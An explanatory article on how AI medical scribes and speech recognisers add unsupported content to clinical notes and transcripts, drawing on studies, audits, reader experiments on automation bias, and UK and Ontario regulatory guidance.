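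Readers often can't tell from the wording that a model has added something unsupported. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe an AI scribe that turned the drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. That error is easy to spot in a cardiology note. But the scribe also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their cancer history, which is harder to spot because such advice is normal in a medical record.

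Training on experts' references makes this worse, because a model learns experts' habit of going beyond the source along with their writing style. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), notes from AI scribes that the province was testing included "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. A doctor who writes this is reporting an examination, even if they never said the result aloud, but a model has no examination to report. The same problem arises when a model writes "unchanged" in an X-ray report without having received an earlier scan. Anyone who later reads these records will assume that somebody examined the patient or compared the scans.

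### How small error rates add up

If each sentence has a probability *e* of being unsupported, and errors are independent, the chance that a document of *n* sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 1% of sentences are unsupported, 26% of 30-sentence notes contain at least one unsupported sentence (1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26). For 100-sentence reports, this rises to 63%. To keep affected 30-sentence notes down to 1%, a system could make only about one error in 3,000 sentences.

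Real errors tend to cluster, because some consultations are harder to summarise than others. For the same average error rate, clustering means that fewer notes contain errors, but those that do contain more of them.

### Errors in clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues tested 18 set-ups, mostly different prompts, on 25 consultations each. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations. The doctors classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

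With 29 sentences per note, errors at this rate would affect 35% of notes if they were independent. The true share was probably lower, because one set-up produced 54 of the hallucinations. That set-up had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. It made 25 major errors, compared with 4 for a set-up without that step.

The researchers sorted hallucinations into four categories that roughly correspond to additions and misstatements. Fabrications (82) and speculation about causes (20) are additions. Statements that negate a clinically relevant fact (56) and mixed-up contexts (33) are mostly misstatements. Additions therefore made up slightly more than half of the hallucinations. This is a smaller share than in the summarisers trained on XSum, as one would expect from a prompted model.

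The study has limits. GPT-4 is now an old model, the consultations were simulated, and the researchers all worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product prompts served as the baseline. Taylor and colleagues studied real visits at the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts. The doctors rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

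| Problem in the draft | Notes affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information left out | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Inaccurate content that nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real content from the visit, misattributed or wrongly included | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The second row contains additions and the third mostly misstatements. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Others included a history of osteoporosis without evidence or told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Apart from bias, which affected only four notes, additions had the highest share of dangerous errors, 9 in 41, although the numbers are small. The survey asked only about inaccurate additions, and including true ones would have raised the count.

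Of the 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained an error that the doctors thought could cause serious harm. If that rate held for the whole pilot, about 400 drafts would have contained one. The doctors were volunteers judging their own visits, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Ontario's tests covered more products but far fewer notes. The purchasing agency Supply Ontario gave vendors two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the scribes' notes. Nine of the 20 approved vendors had systems that fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed details of the patient's mental health in at least one test. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, at least 9 of the 40 notes contained a fabrication.

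Vendors made these notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. However, the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) cautions that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025. A provincial minister also stressed that the errors occurred in testing, not in appointments (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). But the tests were meant to determine which products doctors could buy. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score and a presence in Ontario for 30%, and a vendor could have won approval with a zero for accuracy.

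Some recent results suggest improvement on invented content but not on missing content. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* describes a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues in which 2 of 100 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro contained hallucinations, while 25 left out relevant information. In a 2026 outpatient trial, though, 47% of the staff who answered a survey said their AI scribe had hallucinated. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* lists drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status among the details that scribes recorded although nobody had discussed them. The two results are compatible, because a doctor who writes hundreds of notes will probably encounter even a rare error.

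In some tasks, most hallucinations are still misstatements. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on removing blood clots from the brain's arteries and found hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. Three-quarters of the errors misidentified the side of the body or the reopened vessel. A reader who has the report can check either in seconds.

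Whether a phrase in a clinical note is an addition or a misstatement depends on what the patient said. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that also used video got 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated medication histories. In one case, it recorded a patient's prawn allergy as no known allergy. If the patient had never mentioned allergies, the same entry would have been an addition and much harder to catch.

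Published hallucination rates for medical summaries are hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure is the same as Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence, while other studies count whole summaries, so the difference in units probably explains part of the range. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

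### Words that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers can add content even though their only task is to transcribe audio. Like a language model, OpenAI's widely used recogniser Whisper generates text one token at a time and can continue when there is nothing to transcribe. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes the best-known test, in which Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority.

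That comes to about 50 harmful transcripts in 13,000 clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Koenecke and colleagues found more hallucinations in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity. People with aphasia often pause to find a word, so a system like this can serve them worse than other speakers.

Researchers have since focused on recordings without speech, because the correct transcript is empty and any word the model writes is an addition. In one such test, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the recordings. Its output included subtitle-style phrases and markers for applause, which is consistent with the model having learned from noisy references, because subtitles contain credits and sound descriptions that nobody speaks.

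The hallucination rate depends heavily on the recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.88% for the same model on a different set (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). They cut this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no such loss.

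Newer speech systems have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three of them on files containing only noise, and they produced text for 25% to 29% of the files. The paper's own system, which learned to recognise when a signal is uncertain, did so for 4.5%. These results show that developers can greatly reduce invented text by training a system to stay silent, but they don't replace the 1% that Koenecke and colleagues found, because that figure is for recordings of speech.

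Whisper's transcripts also serve as references for training other models, including the smaller Distil-Whisper. That training would treat any invented sentence in the transcripts as correct. But the harm doesn't necessarily carry over in full. *Calm-Whisper* mentions a finding that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than the original on long recordings.

An AI scribe usually writes its note from a transcript. If the transcript contains an invented sentence, a note that repeats it is faithful to its source but wrong about the consultation.

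### What clinicians notice in drafts

Most developers and health services rely on a clinician to catch these errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works for replies to patients' messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit any draft before "sending" it.

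According to Epocrates, doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the errors adequately. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one doctor sent at least one erroneous reply. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

If those ranges describe the four drafts one by one, 7 to 9 doctors left each draft unedited and at least 13 left its error in. At least four doctors per draft must have changed something else and missed the error. Vendors can easily count edits, but an edited draft has not necessarily been checked. In the California pilot, doctors left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unedited. This doesn't prove carelessness, since the doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed.

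The experiment was small, and the doctors knew that no real patient would receive the replies. But a larger effect appears in research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each image. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

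| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the source mammogram in front of them, yet even the most experienced followed or otherwise missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary practice. It also suggested categories, not prose. The review found no study that had directly tested whether fluent, confident text makes automation bias worse, though it describes this as plausible.

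Thorough checking also takes time. In a New York health system, 75 professionals used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies available to them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) also reports that the system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that never received one, which gave staff more to read. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 messages between patients and doctors and concluded that editing a draft can take longer than writing a reply, according to C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. The drafts often contained errors and unnecessary details. A doctor under time pressure can save time only by trusting such a draft without checking it for errors.

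### What the safeguards catch and miss

Some tools link each sentence of a draft to the part of the source it came from, which makes misstatements much easier to find. A doctor who clicks on "cough for three weeks" and lands on "three days" can see the error without searching the source. An added claim has no source passage to link to. If the tool leaves it unlinked, the missing link is a visible warning. But if the tool always shows the nearest match, it may link "no known allergies" to a question about medication, and a hurried reader could take that for support.

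Asgari and colleagues built the second kind of aid for their annotators, which highlighted the closest matches in the transcript. That suits doctors paid to examine every sentence, but it may work less well in a clinic. Links from the note to the source also can't reveal omissions, because missing information leaves no sentence in the note to link from. And if the link leads to a transcript rather than the audio, it will appear to confirm anything the speech recogniser invented.

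Automatic support checks aren't affected by fatigue, but unsupported sentences are rare in clinical notes, so most of the checks' flags are false. Suppose a checker catches 80% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. At the rate Asgari and colleagues reported, 1,000 sentences contain about 15 unsupported ones. The checker flags 12 of these and misses 3. It also flags 49 supported sentences, so about four in five flags are false.

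An average note would still have fewer than two flags, so doctors would have far less to check than the whole draft. But they may learn to dismiss the flags, or assume that every unflagged sentence is safe. The 5% figure is also optimistic for long documents and subtle errors, where detectors are much less accurate.

Checks that use the model's own uncertainty miss a different kind of error. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, point out that entropy measures fail when a model gives the same wrong output consistently and with high confidence. This is likely to happen with stock phrases. If most notes in the training data contain "no known drug allergies", a model may assign a high probability to that phrase in the next note, whatever the patient said.

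A prompt can give the model a faithful alternative to unsupported content. In one of their most successful prompts, Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 to record the status of a problem as "unknown" if the transcript didn't include it. Compared with an earlier structured prompt, the new one reduced major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10 over 25 notes. The researchers changed several instructions at once, so it is unclear how much the "unknown" option contributed. The same prompt also required GPT-4 to record in every note whether the patient had drug allergies. A model given such an instruction may invent an answer if it has no way to mark the information as missing.

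Of these safeguards, only human sign-off can draw on what happened in the room. A doctor can remember that no examination took place, and can notice an omission. But the reader studies suggest that doctors often miss errors. The Auditor General of Ontario recommends that scribes require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note. This would make responsibility clear, but a doctor can confirm after only glancing at the note.

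### Human errors and useful additions

Clinicians' notes are an imperfect standard. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a human-written note contains on average one error and four omissions. In one of their experiments, members of their clinical team wrote notes from the same kind of transcripts. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's and fewer omissions. Even with only the transcript to work from, the team members added things it didn't support, much as the journalists and crowdworkers who wrote training references did.

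The researchers also say that their best prompts brought major errors below the human rate, but the comparison is uneven because the human figure of four omissions per note isn't limited to major ones. Their best-known set-up made 10 major omissions in 25 notes, or 0.4 per note. Including its 74 minor omissions, it left out 3.4 items per note, which is close to the human figure.

Other comparisons give mixed results. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in AI summaries of simulated patient records and 12 in summaries by other clinicians. They labelled only one of the 11 a hallucination. The AI summary gave "worsening control" as the reason a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication, but the reason in the record was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose. In an older test, *Developing and Evaluating Large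 Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated physicians' notes higher than model-written ones for correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and safety (4.50 against 4.06).

An AI scribe can make errors and still be worth using, and the fair comparison is with the notes that busy doctors would write themselves. That comparison should include who can detect the errors, because a doctor may approve a draft without giving each line the thought that writing it would have required.

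A strict ban on additions would also remove helpful content. For *What’s Going On With Me*, researchers had GPT-4 rewrite hospital discharge letters so that patients could understand them. Of 860 sentences, 207 (24.1%) contained medical information that was not in the original. Reviewers judged 31 of the 860 medically incorrect. Even if all 31 were additions, the other 176 additions were not judged incorrect.

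Many such additions explain a disease or a treatment, and readers can check these explanations in any medical reference, unlike a claim about one patient's allergies. A sensible rule for medical tools would allow general explanations, preferably labelled as such, and require that the record support every statement about the patient.

### What health authorities require

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells health organisations to ensure that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. Each organisation should appoint a clinical safety officer, prepare a safety case and hazard log, train its staff, and audit its notes for accuracy. NHS England lists "overreliance or automation bias" among the risks to manage. It also keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions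 are complete.

A scribe's purpose determines whether it must also meet the rules for medical devices. NHS England's position in April 2025 was that products using generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device" (HTN, *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption*, 2025). The Auditor General of Ontario cited the requirement to register such products as an example for the province to follow.

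The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has since set a different boundary for when a scribe counts as a medical device. According to its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, a scribe is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. It becomes one if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses, or to save notes and order tests without review. A scribe that only summarises also counts as a device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

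The MHRA treats hallucination as a known hazard and expects manufacturers to reduce it through design and other protections before they turn to warnings. However, unintended hallucination doesn't by itself change a product's classification. A summariser that occasionally adds a diagnosis nobody made can remain outside the device rules if its maker didn't intend this and a clinician reviews the output. The exemption therefore depends on clinician review, which performed poorly in the reader studies.

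Products outside the device rules still have to meet NHS clinical safety standards. NHS England also asks organisations to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, which may be difficult because AI scribes are proprietary and differ from one another. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 study at one medical group, the evidence on safety came from clinicians who audited their own notes.

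Ontario's guidelines tell doctors to review scribes' notes, but at the time of the audit the province did not require doctors to confirm that they had done so. Supply Ontario has agreed, at least in part, to all the auditor's recommendations on buying AI systems, including the one to build that confirmation into the software.
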